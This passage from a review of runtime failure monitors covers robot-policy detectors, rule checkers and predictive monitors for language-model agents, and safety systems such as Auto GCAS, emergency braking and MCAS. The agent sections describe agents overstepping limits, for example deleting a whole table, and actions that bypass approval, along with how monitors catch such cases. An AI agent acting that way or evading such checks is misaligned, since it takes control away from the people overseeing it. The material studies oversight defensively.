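| SAFE-MLP | 0% | 8% | 41% | 77% | 0.75 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% | 0.53 |
| Robometer | 0% | 34% | 62% | 72% | 0.56 |

Progress Probes missed more failures than the others, but it was trained on 300 successful runs and no failed ones, while SAFE and this version of Robometer were trained on both kinds. It is also much faster than Robometer, taking 0.026 milliseconds per check compared with 550.

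Late detections are less impressive than they look because in many simulators a failed run continues until the time limit, while a successful one stops early. A long run is therefore probably a failed one. On one set of simulated tasks, Jadhav and colleagues calculate that an alarm based only on elapsed time would catch every failure with a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. The score in Progress Probes also depends on elapsed time, so at step 250 in the example it is 0.25 even if the probe estimates that nothing remains to be done. Some of its late alarms may therefore show only that the run is overdue, and a slow but successful robot will also set it off.

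The researchers also recorded 120 runs of a real robot arm, 20 for each of six tasks. They paired moments after a failure with normal moments and compared the scores. When the arm stacked blocks, the failure moment had the higher score in 87 per cent of pairs. When it poured coffee beans, the figure was only 26 per cent, much worse than chance. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that a few spilled beans occupy too little of the image to change the activations. Yet probes trained without the pouring task scored 84 per cent on it. With only 20 runs per task, it is hard to know how reliable either figure is.

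### FIPER and ReAP: novelty, uncertainty and forecasts

FIPER, which Römer and colleagues presented in 2025, combines the novelty of what the robot sees with uncertainty about what it will do. Like Sentinel, it needs no recorded failures.

ReAP instead forecasts what a proposed action will lead to. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, build it in two stages:

1. A detector learns to compress camera images into a short list of numbers and convert the list into a risk score between 0 and 1. Its target is 0 throughout a successful run, and in a failed run it rises steadily from 0 to 1.
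2. A predictor receives the current list and the policy's next planned actions, and learns to forecast the list after those actions. The detector from the first stage then scores the forecast.

ReAP raises an alarm if the present or forecast risk is too high. Because it checks the actions before the robot carries them out, a designer could use it to block them as a shield does, but without a shield's guarantee.

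Liu and colleagues compared monitors on four combinations of a policy and a set of simulated tasks. They report three combined scores, from which we can calculate the separate detection and false-alarm rates. B is the balanced accuracy, and T is the average time of the first alarm in failed runs, as a share of the run, with a missed failure counted as 1. W is a version of B that gives less credit for late alarms. The detection rate is therefore D = 1 + 2(B − W) − T, and the false-alarm rate is 1 + D − 2B. The table gives approximate values as detection rate / false-alarm rate. OpenVLA, π0, π0.5 and Fast-WAM are the robot policies.

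| Policy and tasks | STAC | FIPER | SAFE-MLP | ReAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | – | 69% / 7% | 49% / 12% | 81% / 27% |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 94% / 79% | 85% / 12% | 84% / 11% | 78% / 5% |
| π0.5, RoboTwin | 75% / 64% | 85% / 22% | 55% / 22% | 86% / 29% |
| Fast-WAM, RoboTwin | 77% / 76% | 52% / 33% | 30% / 18% | 66% / 11% |

ReAP has the best combined score for accuracy and timeliness (W) in every row, but with two of the policies it raises false alarms on more than a quarter of successful runs. For OpenVLA, its alarms on failed runs came on average 17 per cent of the way through, compared with 73 per cent for FIPER. An alarm as early as ReAP's may mean only that the detector recognises a task the policy usually fails, which is why Jadhav and colleagues compare only runs of the same task.

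The forecasts help less than the design suggests. The predictor alone was about as accurate as the detector alone and raised alarms only slightly earlier, by about 2 per cent of the run on average. It looks ahead only as far as the planned actions extend. It does use those actions, since its balanced accuracy with OpenVLA fell from 76 to 67 per cent when the researchers substituted actions from another run.

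On a real robot, ReAP had a balanced accuracy of 71 per cent for folding cloth, 90 for stacking plates and 80 for picking up cubes. The forecast added about 14 milliseconds to each decision. The researchers recorded the alarms without letting them affect the robot, so the test does not show whether acting on them would have prevented any failures.

The table also shows that a monitor can do much worse outside the paper that introduced it. STAC's false-alarm rate was 7 per cent when its inventors tested it on changed boxes, but it is between 64 and 79 per cent here. Bhardwaj and colleagues likewise found it no better than chance. This may be partly because its inventors used policies trained for a single task. But SAFE-MLP's results vary even with the same policy and benchmark. For OpenVLA on familiar LIBERO-10 tasks, Park and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 82 per cent, while Liu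 and colleagues report 69 per cent.

### Setting the threshold on successful runs

Engineers set the thresholds for most of these monitors using successful runs, which limits false alarms but not missed failures. For STAC, they record the final sum of distances in each successful run and take the 95th percentile as the threshold. The sum never falls during a run, so a run that ends below the threshold was below it at every earlier check. By the same reasoning as for the conformal margin, about 5 per cent of new successful runs should cause a false alarm.

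The chair-pushing test used only ten successful runs for calibration, too few to guarantee a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent or less. Even if the threshold is the highest of the ten scores, the expected rate is 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent.

Other scores rise and fall during a normal run, for example when the robot grasps an object. SAFE and the method of Park and colleagues therefore use a threshold that changes with time. At each moment, the threshold is the average score of successful runs at that point plus a margin.

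A threshold set for one task may not suit another. Suppose a successful run of one task involves 20 new plans, each adding about 1 to STAC's sum, so engineers set the threshold at 25. In a new task with 40 plans, the sum would reach about 40 and trigger an alarm in every successful run. With only 10 plans, the sum would stay near 10 in a successful run, and a failing robot could be more than twice as erratic as usual without triggering an alarm. Progress Probes has a related problem, because nobody knows the average length of a successful run until the robot has completed some.

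Recalibrating on the new task corrects the threshold but does not change how the monitor scores runs. If failed runs no longer score higher than successful ones, no threshold separates them. Jadhav and colleagues found this problem in recorded runs of four vision-language-action models on real robot arms. A monitor ranked the failed run above the successful one in 62 per cent of pairs on the task used to train it, but in 54 per cent after a switch to another task and another version of the policy.

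### Monitors that keep learning after deployment

Their remedy uses the outcome of each run to update the monitor. The monitor is a small network that converts the policy's activations into 130 numbers, z, and multiplies them by weights, θ, to get a risk score. Only θ changes after deployment. After each run, the monitor chooses the θ that minimises

Σ w(y − θ·z)² + a‖θ − θ₀‖²,

apart from a small stabilising term. The sum covers every decision in the runs so far, and y is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one. The factor w gives long and short runs equal weight and slightly favours recent ones. The second term keeps θ close to its original value θ₀ until enough outcomes have accumulated.

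The threshold changes only after successful runs, because only those can contain a false alarm. With a target false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, the threshold rises by 0.045 after a false alarm and falls by 0.005 after a successful run without one. These changes cancel out when one successful run in ten causes a false alarm, so the long-run rate stays near the target even if the score predicts failure poorly. After N successful runs, the rate is guaranteed only to be within 21/N of the target, which is 21 percentage points after 100 runs and about 2 after 1,000.

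In simulations where lighting, objects or cameras changed without warning, the learning monitor ranked failures better than the unchanged one in four of five sets of tasks, by 2 to 5 percentage points. On the hardest tasks, it flagged 48 per cent of failing runs before the time of the fastest success, compared with 39 per cent for the unchanged monitor. Its false alarm rate was 8 to 9 per cent overall, but 19 to 37 per cent when lighting and objects changed together.

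In the test with real robots, the researchers replayed 434 recorded runs. After a switch, the learning monitor ranked failures correctly in 66 per cent of pairs and the unchanged one in 54 per cent. Before any switch, the learning monitor scored 56 per cent, below the unchanged one at 62 and SAFE-MLP at 68. The researchers report no false-alarm rate because each monitor had only five runs for calibration, too few for a useful estimate.

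After a switch, the two monitors were level over the first ten runs, but by runs 21 to 30 the learning one was ahead by 71 per cent to 51. That delay is acceptable for a robot that drops blocks, but not for a machine whose first failure is fatal. Also, if the alarm stops the robot, nobody finds out whether the run would have failed, so the monitor has no outcome to learn from.

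## Monitors for software agents built on language models

A language model can control software much as a learned policy controls a robot arm. The model receives a request and writes a tool call, which names a program and supplies its arguments, such as "delete file" and the file's location. The runtime, the program that connects the model to its tools, executes the call and adds the result to the text the model reads next. Engineers call a system that repeats this loop an agent.

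A wrong answer in a chat does no damage until somebody acts on it. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, point out that an agent's mistake can delete a record or send a payment before anyone reads it. They cite a failure described by Microsoft's security testers, in which an agent asked to "get rid of" one record deletes the whole database table. Errors also build up, because a guess at one step becomes an assumption in the next.

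But if an agent can affect the world only through tool calls, the runtime can hold each call until a check has finished.

### Checking each call against written rules

*NOMOS* (2026) turns a company's written policy into rules that a program checks before each tool call. Each rule lists the tools it guards, a condition, and the policy sentence it enforces. A "forbidden" rule blocks the call while the condition holds, and a "precondition" rule blocks it until the condition holds. In an airline example, a forbidden rule blocks the tool that changes flights when the ticket is basic economy. An agent that tries to change such a ticket receives an error naming the rule and the policy sentence, so it can plan something else.

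The checker relies only on tool results and the user's messages, so the agent can't get a tool call approved by claiming that the user agreed. Each confirmation covers only one attempt, so the agent has to ask again if the call fails.

Some tool calls are harmless separately but dangerous together. In an example from *ToolGuardian* (2026), an agent reads a company database and then updates a project page on an outside service. The task permits both calls, but together they could leak data, so a rule about their order blocks the update. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) provides a language for writing such rules and enforces them while the model generates the call.

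*MENTOR* (2026) also intervenes during generation, by changing the probabilities of the next piece of text. If an agent may email colleagues but not outsiders, MENTOR keeps the tool name "send email" available, because some calls with it are safe, and makes only the outside addresses unlikely. This resembles a shield placed before the agent. MENTOR can also return its verdict and advice along with the tool's output.

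A simpler approach is to put the rules in the model's instructions. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian compared this with checks in the runtime, using seven models and 144 simulated scenarios in personnel and server management. In the 120 hazardous scenarios, the agent lacked a required detail, confirmation of the system's state, or the user's authorisation. The 24 safe scenarios supplied what was missing. The table shows four of the models. Each cell gives the share of hazardous scenarios in which the agent was stopped or paused, followed by the share of safe ones it completed.

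| Model | No policy | Policy in the instructions | Checks in the runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |

With the policy in its instructions, GPT-4o completed only one of the 24 safe tasks, because it kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. Runtime checks stopped more hazardous actions for every model. They also made most models more useful, though Llama completed fewer safe tasks than it did with no policy.

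The comparison favours the runtime checks because they were built to detect the same three categories of hazard that it includes. The safe set is also small, with only 24 tasks, so Llama's 75 per cent (18 tasks) has a 95 per cent confidence interval from 53 to 90 per cent.

Rules can improve an agent's work as well as its safety. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that short checks on a call's arguments and the database can raise task success, because they prevent silent errors that the agent could not repair later. But an action can follow every rule and still be a mistake. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that edits a program before establishing that the change is needed. It proposes checking whether the agent has gathered evidence for the edit.

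### Estimating the risk of the next few steps

A rule checker responds to the call in front of it. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, define a predictive monitor that estimates what the agent will do next. The definition has three ingredients:

- a property f, which assigns a verdict to every finite history of inputs and outputs: satisfied, violated, or neither yet
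- a pattern π, which is a set of verdict sequences, such as all those that contain "violated"
- a horizon k, the number of future steps to consider.

Write h for the history so far and h_j for the history after j more steps. The monitor computes

Pr[(f(h), f(h₁), …, f(h_k)) ∈ π],

the probability that the pattern appears in the current step or the next k.

Nobody can calculate this probability exactly for a large language model, so the monitor estimates it. It samples several possible continuations from the model, checks each one against the rule, and calculates the share that break it. Suppose the rule is "do not ship the product until payment is confirmed" and k is 3. If the agent ships too early in 3 of 20 continuations, the estimated risk is 15 per cent.

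Twenty samples give only a rough estimate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 3 to 38 per cent. They are even less useful for rare violations. If the true risk is 1 per cent, there is an 82 per cent chance that none of the 20 continuations will show a violation, and the monitor needs 299 samples for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. Alamdari and colleagues' algorithm also leaves the later inputs in each continuation empty, so the forecast omits what the tools would have returned, even though those results may cause the violation.

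When the risk passes a threshold, the monitor can generate five outputs and choose the one with the fewest predicted violations, remind the model of the rule it is about to break, or switch to a copy of the model instructed only to obey the rules. Alamdari and colleagues tested these three methods with k = 3 in a delivery-planning problem, a cooking game and a simulated science laboratory, with 40 runs for each method and environment. For every combination of model and environment, at least one method reduced violations without significantly lowering task performance. Developers would still have to find out which method works for their agent. The researchers also chose models that broke rules fairly often, so the benefit may be smaller for stronger models.

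*ProbGuard* (2025) replaces the sampling with a Markov chain, a model that gives the probability of moving from each simplified state to the next. The monitor uses it to estimate the probability that the run will stay safe, and intervenes when this falls below a threshold. It added a delay of under 50 milliseconds for agents controlling simulated robots and about 100 milliseconds for simulated driving. But someone has to choose the simplified states, and the monitor can't predict a danger that they don't represent.

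### Language models as helpers, formal rules as judges

A temporal-logic monitor needs a list of the events that happened at each step, but an agent produces ordinary text. Alamdari and colleagues use one language model to label the events and a logic program to decide whether they break a rule. In their comparison, small models that only labelled events did better than the largest models doing both jobs.

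A controlled test suggests why. The models had to say whether one event eventually followed another in an artificial record. Smaller models began to make mistakes when the events were about 10 steps apart, and did little better than guessing at longer distances. The strongest models handled this rule well but became less accurate with more complex rules. Giving the judges a correct list of events did not reliably help in the main comparison, so they had more trouble with order and timing than with recognising events.

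*Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) proposes a wider role for language models. Engineers usually receive requirements in ordinary language, and translating them into logic is slow and error-prone. A language model could draft the logical formulas, fill in events that the sensors missed, or suggest likely future events to a predictive monitor. For example, a model trained on driving records might predict that a car will brake once a pedestrian approaches a crossing.

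Ferrando nevertheless argues that engineers should use formal methods to build the monitor and enforce its verdicts, because language models produce false information and offer no guarantees. If a prediction looks unreliable, the monitor should discard it and return to its ordinary verdicts. The paper presents a vision without experiments, but Alamdari and colleagues' results support this division of labour.

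A monitor that discards bad predictions can still fail because of wrong labels or mistranslated rules. Alamdari and colleagues prove that their monitor's verdicts are correct only if the labels are perfect. If the labelling model labels a payment as received when it never arrived, the monitor will apply its rule correctly and still let the agent ship the product. A mistranslated rule is just as dangerous, because the monitor will enforce the wrong rule.

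Some judgements are also hard to formalise. A user may authorise an action by writing "go ahead and delete the staging database as we discussed", which a search for the word "confirm" would miss. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian therefore have a separate language model, which can't see the agent's reasoning, decide whether the user has authorised the action. A designer who wants a formal check could require the user to press a button for the specific action, but this would interrupt the user more often.

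### Calls that the runtime cannot take back

*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the information an agent holds from the changes it has made. The runtime can always restore the agent's text to an earlier point by deleting everything after it, but this does not unsend an email. According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), few agent systems can undo their decisions, and even fewer can undo effects outside the system.

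Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, treats a call as reversible if the runtime can restore the previous state without outside help. The runtime holds the changes from a reversible call in a buffer, then commits or discards them. An irreversible call goes through four steps: the agent requests it, a person or a fixed policy approves or rejects it, the runtime executes it if approved, and a log records each stage.

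Designers can make more calls reversible by having every tool save what it needs to undo its work, as in *CoAgent* (2026). Before deleting a database, for example, the tool copies the contents. Emails and payments cannot be undone this way, so when several agents work together, CoAgent's runtime rejects these calls until the agents ahead in the order have committed their work. *MemTX* (2026) delays an irreversible call until the agent has committed the belief behind it, such as the belief that a customer is entitled to a refund.

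It can be hard to tell whether a tool call is reversible. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: someone has recorded the old state in full, the agent or its user has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Even then, restoring a saved file can erase a colleague's later edits. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools into five classes of reversibility. When one of the researchers reviewed a sample with AI assistance, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the original class, and most of the others were stricter.

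*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) instead searches for a sequence of calls that would undo the proposed one. Each step gets a score between 0 and 1, and the whole sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. If cancelling a booking recovers everything except a small fee, the step might score 0.9. A step that can't be undone scores 0. The monitor blocks the call if it finds no complete sequence or the sequence's score is below 0.8.

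In simulated customer service, this raised the average task reward in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and domain. The reward of a small model, Qwen3-8B, rose from 0.35 to 0.46 for airline bookings, but that of the larger gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.46 to 0.21 in a retail shop. Some of the loss may have been worthwhile, since reward doesn't measure prevented harm, but an irreversible call can be exactly what the customer wants.

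Asking a person avoids these refusals but takes up that person's time. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs that contained no attack, and their default policy would have asked for approval about 1.6 times per run. Metere argues that people who receive too many requests start to approve everything. He proposes testing an agent's add-on instructions in advance, so that the runtime asks only about actions the tests did not cover. His concern about too many requests is reasonable, although he does not measure how people respond and his company develops such a runtime.

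### What can be judged before, during and after a run

A monitor may miss a failure because its method is poor or because the record contains no sign of the failure yet. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests monitors with three amounts of information. Before a run, a monitor receives only the agent's task and its tools, and must identify unnecessary tools. During the run, it receives the steps so far and predicts whether the run will fail. Afterwards, it receives the whole record and can be used to determine whether the run failed and which step caused the failure.

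The early-warning test uses ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the alarm threshold changes. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen failed run has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose three failed runs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two successful runs score 0.5 and 0.2. The failed run scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

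| Type of run | Number of runs | Lowest early-warning score | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 376 | 0.534 | 0.818 |
| Customer service | 660 | 0.541 | 0.645 |

Each of these figures is an average over four points, when the monitor had seen 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of the run. The averages make the warnings look earlier than they were, because the run was already over at the last point. In customer service, no method reached the researchers' target of 0.70 at any point.

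Another weakness of the coding scores is that failed runs were usually shorter. A predictor that used only the size of the run scored 0.794 at the 25 per cent mark, and adding information about how the steps depended on one another raised the score by only 0.005, which could be chance. A quarter of a short run is also shorter than a quarter of a long one, so the size of the excerpt indicates how long the whole run will be, which is information a monitor in service wouldn't have. Even a good ranking would not settle whether to intervene, because that also depends on how much is lost by stopping a run that would have succeeded.

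The test before the run contained a different shortcut. Zhao and colleagues tried a rule that keeps the first tool on the agent's list and marks all the others as unnecessary, without reading their names. On one of the six data sources, the rule found all 510 unnecessary tools with no false alarms, because the program that collected the data had always put the tool the user needed at the top of the list, followed by the attacker's tools. A language model scored 0.99 out of 1 on the same source, but between 0.36 and 0.74 on three sources where other language models had supplied the answers. The researchers found the flaw because they scored each source separately, whereas a single combined score would have hidden it.

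Even with the whole record of a failed run, language models often fail to identify the decisive mistake. The best model in the main comparison, GPT-5.5, identified it in 45 per cent of 126 failed runs, compared with 12 per cent for random guessing. In a separate test, the newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 identified it in 45 to 50 per cent of runs.

### Monitoring agents in use

The runtimes that developers described in 2026 rely more on permissions and logs than on early warning. *Agentao* (2026) describes a runtime that labels each proposed tool call "allow", "prompt" or "deny", based on fixed safety checks, restrictions for the current task, the user's rules and each tool's defaults. Some of the fixed checks run before the ordinary rules, so a broad permission can't override them. The runtime also reports its decisions to the program it is embedded in.

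Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a setting that requires confirmation before system-level actions. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian consider a general setting like this too crude and want each confirmation request to show exactly what the agent is about to change.

Metere's runtime also compares its log with what changed. Every change should match an approved call, and every call recorded as successful should match a change. This comparison reveals actions that bypassed approval and calls that affected the wrong file, but only after they have happened. It can't detect wrong content written to the right file. When the agent uses add-on instructions that have passed testing, the runtime also makes the comparison during the session and ends the session if it finds a mismatch.

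In Metere's own test, language models generated 4,816 attacks and 4,908 legitimate requests. The basic runtime blocked 76 per cent of the attacks and none of the legitimate requests. With an added behavioural monitor, it blocked 80 per cent of the attacks and 0.6 per cent of the legitimate requests. Some of the "attacks" that got through were harmless, because the model had refused to write an attack or had produced unusable text. Attacks made up about half of the test, which is probably far more than in ordinary use.

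## Protective systems in service: aircraft, cars and data centres

Most of the results so far come from simulators, recorded runs or laboratory robots, where researchers know which runs failed. Measuring how well a protective system works in service is harder, because nobody can repeat a flight without the system to see whether the aircraft would have crashed. Investigators instead judge single incidents or compare protected machines with unprotected ones. Engineers can easily run experiments only in data centres.

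### Ground-collision avoidance on fighter aircraft

A fighter pilot who faints, loses orientation or concentrates too hard on a target can fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The US Air Force began fitting F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in 2014.

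The system gets the aircraft's position from GPS and the shape of the ground from a stored map, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow in a recovery. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* reports that when this path touches the terrain profile, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g, five times the acceleration of gravity.

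An F-16 diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second loses 100 metres of height every second, so a one-second roll uses 100 metres. About 1 g of the 5 g offsets the aircraft's weight, and the other 4 g bends its path into an arc with a radius of roughly 1,020 metres. Levelling out along this arc takes another 1,020 × (1 − cos 30°), or 137 metres. Over flat ground, the system doesn't need to act until the aircraft is about 240 metres up. A warning that gave the pilot two seconds to react would have to sound at about 440 metres, where many pilots on a low attack run would still be diving on purpose.

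Because the system acts automatically, it can wait longer before intervening, which is how its designers kept it from annoying pilots. Air Combat Command lists avoiding unnecessary activations as a requirement ahead of preventing collisions. Automatic action also helps when a pilot cannot respond to a warning. Thuloweit describes a trainee who lost consciousness under high acceleration and survived because the aircraft pulled itself out of the dive.

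Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, the highest published count. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Neither page is dated, so the counts may differ because one is older. The laboratory also claims that the system can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths caused by flying into the ground. If those are 75 per cent of all F-16 pilot deaths, the system could prevent nearly three-quarters of them all.

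The 98 per cent figure is a developer's claim, and checking it would require the number of protected aircraft that crashed anyway as well as the number of saves. Counting saves also takes judgement, because a pilot might have recovered unaided a moment later. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three incidents involving the F-22, which has a different version of the system. The Air Force Safety Center counts all three as saves, while Lockheed Martin considers only one of them definite. Still, the case of the unconscious trainee is strong evidence that the system can prevent a crash, and the armed forces keep installing it on more aircraft. The F-35 has had it since 2019, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy's Super Hornets and Growlers are next.

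### Automatic emergency braking: measured crash reductions

Automatic emergency braking uses cameras, radar or both to measure the distance to an object ahead and how fast the car is approaching it. The system brakes if it predicts a collision and the driver has not responded. Its effect is much easier to estimate than that of Auto GCAS because researchers can compare millions of cars that have it with millions that do not.

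The largest study is *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) by PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). An independent organisation, MITRE, did the analysis. It linked manufacturers' records of 98 million vehicles to police reports from 16 states, identifying 7.7 million vehicles involved in crashes between 2016 and 2023.

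The police reports don't show how far each car had travelled, so the researchers used a comparison called quasi-induced exposure. They assumed that emergency braking affects how often a car runs into the one in front but not how often another car hits it from behind. The number of times a car is hit from behind then indicates how much it is on the road. If cars without the system strike others 100 times for every 100 times they are hit, and cars with it strike others 51 times for every 100, the reduction is 49 per cent. The researchers also used a regression to adjust for factors such as the driver's age, the weather and the speed limit.

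| Feature and type of crash | Severity | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking, front-to-rear | All crashes | 49.1% | 48.5 to 49.7% |
| Emergency braking, front-to-rear | Moderate injury or worse | 55.3% | 53.8 to 56.8% |
| Emergency braking, front-to-rear | Serious injury or death | 41.8% | 36.2 to 46.9% |
| Pedestrian braking, people on foot or bicycles | Any injury | 8.5% | 3.6 to 13.2% |
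| Lane departure warning only, leaving the road | All crashes | 2% | −0.5 to 4.7% |
| Lane departure warning with lane keeping, leaving the road | All crashes | 5.3% | 3.1 to 7.4% |

The system is less effective against the worst crashes. PARTS attributes this partly to high speeds and impaired drivers. It was also less effective in bad weather, on poor road surfaces and in full-size pickups. But it has improved, reducing all front-to-rear crashes by 45.5 per cent in cars of model years 2015 to 2017 and by 51.6 per cent in those of 2021 to 2023 (the study's summary gives 44 and 53).

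The last two rows compare a system that only warns with one that also steers. The warning alone had no statistically significant effect. This supports automatic action, but only weakly, because the two confidence intervals overlap and nobody knows how many drivers had switched the features off.

The main figure of 49 per cent seems reliable, since the sample is huge and the remaining differences between drivers are unlikely to explain a reduction of that size. However, the comparison assumes that emergency braking does not change how often a car is hit from behind. A car that brakes suddenly may be hit more often, which would make the system look better than it is. If emergency braking raised the number of such collisions by 10 per cent, the true reduction in striking crashes would be 44 per cent rather than 49, and the study would not reveal the additional collisions.

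### False braking and the American rules

Automatic braking systems sometimes brake unnecessarily. *NHTSA*, an article in the truckers' magazine Land Line, lists drivers' accounts of trucks that braked for the shadow of an overpass or for guardrails on a bend. In May 2023 NHTSA opened an investigation into certain Freightliner trucks after 18 complaints, some about trucks that stopped completely in a traffic lane. The investigation is still open. These complaints aren't enough to calculate a false-alarm rate, because drivers don't report every event and the number of hours driven is missing.

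The truckers' representative quoted in the article argues that results for cars do not apply to trucks, because trucks vary in weight and load. A tanker full of moving liquid has to be stopped differently from a van trailer full of paper towels. A braking system with a fixed model of its vehicle would therefore miscalculate the point of no return for some loads.

The US standard for automatic emergency braking in cars and light trucks, FMVSS 127, requires much more than most existing systems can reliably do. Vehicles must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 miles an hour, brake automatically for vehicles at up to 90 and for pedestrians at up to 45, and detect pedestrians in the dark, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. The system must also warn the driver if it malfunctions, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards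 Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024).

High speeds are harder because the system has to decide while the obstacle is further away. With the brakes and delay of the earlier example, a car travelling at 25 miles an hour must react 13 metres from a stationary obstacle, but at 62 miles an hour it must react 62 metres away. A distant object is harder to identify, and the driver may be about to steer round it.

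CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for automatic emergency braking from September 2029 to September 2031. The agency cited preliminary tests in which model year 2025 cars struggled at high speeds and in low light. Safety advocates call the delay unnecessary. The carmakers' association has sued to block the rule and predicts that cars built to meet it would brake erratically. According to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report, NHTSA had estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year and cost 354 million dollars a year.

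The dispute is over the stricter standard, not whether cars should have automatic emergency braking. By late 2023, the 20 manufacturers that had made a voluntary commitment were fitting some form of it to at least 95 per cent of their vehicles. Buyers still have little official information comparing how well the systems protect pedestrians. NHTSA planned to add pedestrian braking to its new-car ratings for model year 2026, but Shepardson (2025) reports that the agency postponed the change by a year at the industry's request.

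### The Boeing 737 MAX: acting on one faulty sensor

Boeing gave the 737 MAX a function called MCAS to correct the aircraft's handling when its nose was high. On any one flight, MCAS read the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, from only one of the two small vanes on the fuselage. It made no forecast, but adjusted the horizontal tail to push the nose down if the measured angle was too large while a pilot was flying manually with the flaps up.

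On 29 October 2018 Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea near Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found in its 2019 final report that the left angle-of-attack vane, a wrongly calibrated replacement, read about 21 degrees higher than the right. The flight-control software MCAS therefore pushed the nose down although the aircraft was not close to stalling. The pilots could counter it with a switch on the control column, but it started again five seconds after they released the switch. They countered it more than 20 times before they lost control. In March 2019 a faulty vane reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which also crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

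Comparing the two vanes' readings would have exposed the error at once. The comparison could not have shown which vane was faulty, but switching MCAS off would have been a safe response in either case, because an airliner can fly normally without it. The crew that flew the Lion Air aircraft the day before encountered the same fault, cut the electric power to the tail adjustment and landed safely.

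Boeing had also assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct an unwanted activation, and the Indonesian investigators concluded that this assumption was wrong. The pilots had several other alarms to deal with, and their manuals did not mention MCAS. In the redesign that the US Federal Aviation Administration approved in November 2020, MCAS compares the vanes and stays off if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It also acts only once each time the angle becomes too large, and pilots can always overpower it by pulling on the column.

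### The Uber crash: waiting to rule out a false alarm

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car under computer control killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, the radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 110 metres away and travelling at 44 miles an hour. The software then classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it changed the category, it discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not provided for people who cross the road away from a pedestrian crossing.

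The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber's engineers were worried about false alarms and had programmed a one-second pause, during which the software could check the danger and the human operator could take over. After the pause, the car was programmed to brake hard only if that would prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gently. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact. The operator had been looking at her phone, and the board named her inattention as the probable cause, with Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors.

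By the time the software detected the emergency, its failure to predict Herzberg's path had made the collision unavoidable. The car was about 22 metres from her and needed 26 to stop at the software's maximum braking of 7 metres per second squared. Immediate braking would still have cut the impact speed from 39 miles an hour to about 17, ignoring the time the brakes take to respond, so the pause and the all-or-nothing braking rule made the collision much more severe.

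Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during computer control, to keep the two systems from interfering. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product, but the results suggest that an independent and much simpler mechanism could have saved her. After the crash, Uber removed the pause and left Volvo's system switched on.

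### Predicting disk failures in data centres

Any one disk is unlikely to fail soon, but a large data centre has so many that some fail every day, giving engineers thousands of failures to learn from. Disks record their own condition, for example by counting the damaged sectors they have replaced. A predictor reads these records and flags disks that will probably fail within days. Operators can then copy the data elsewhere and replace those disks.

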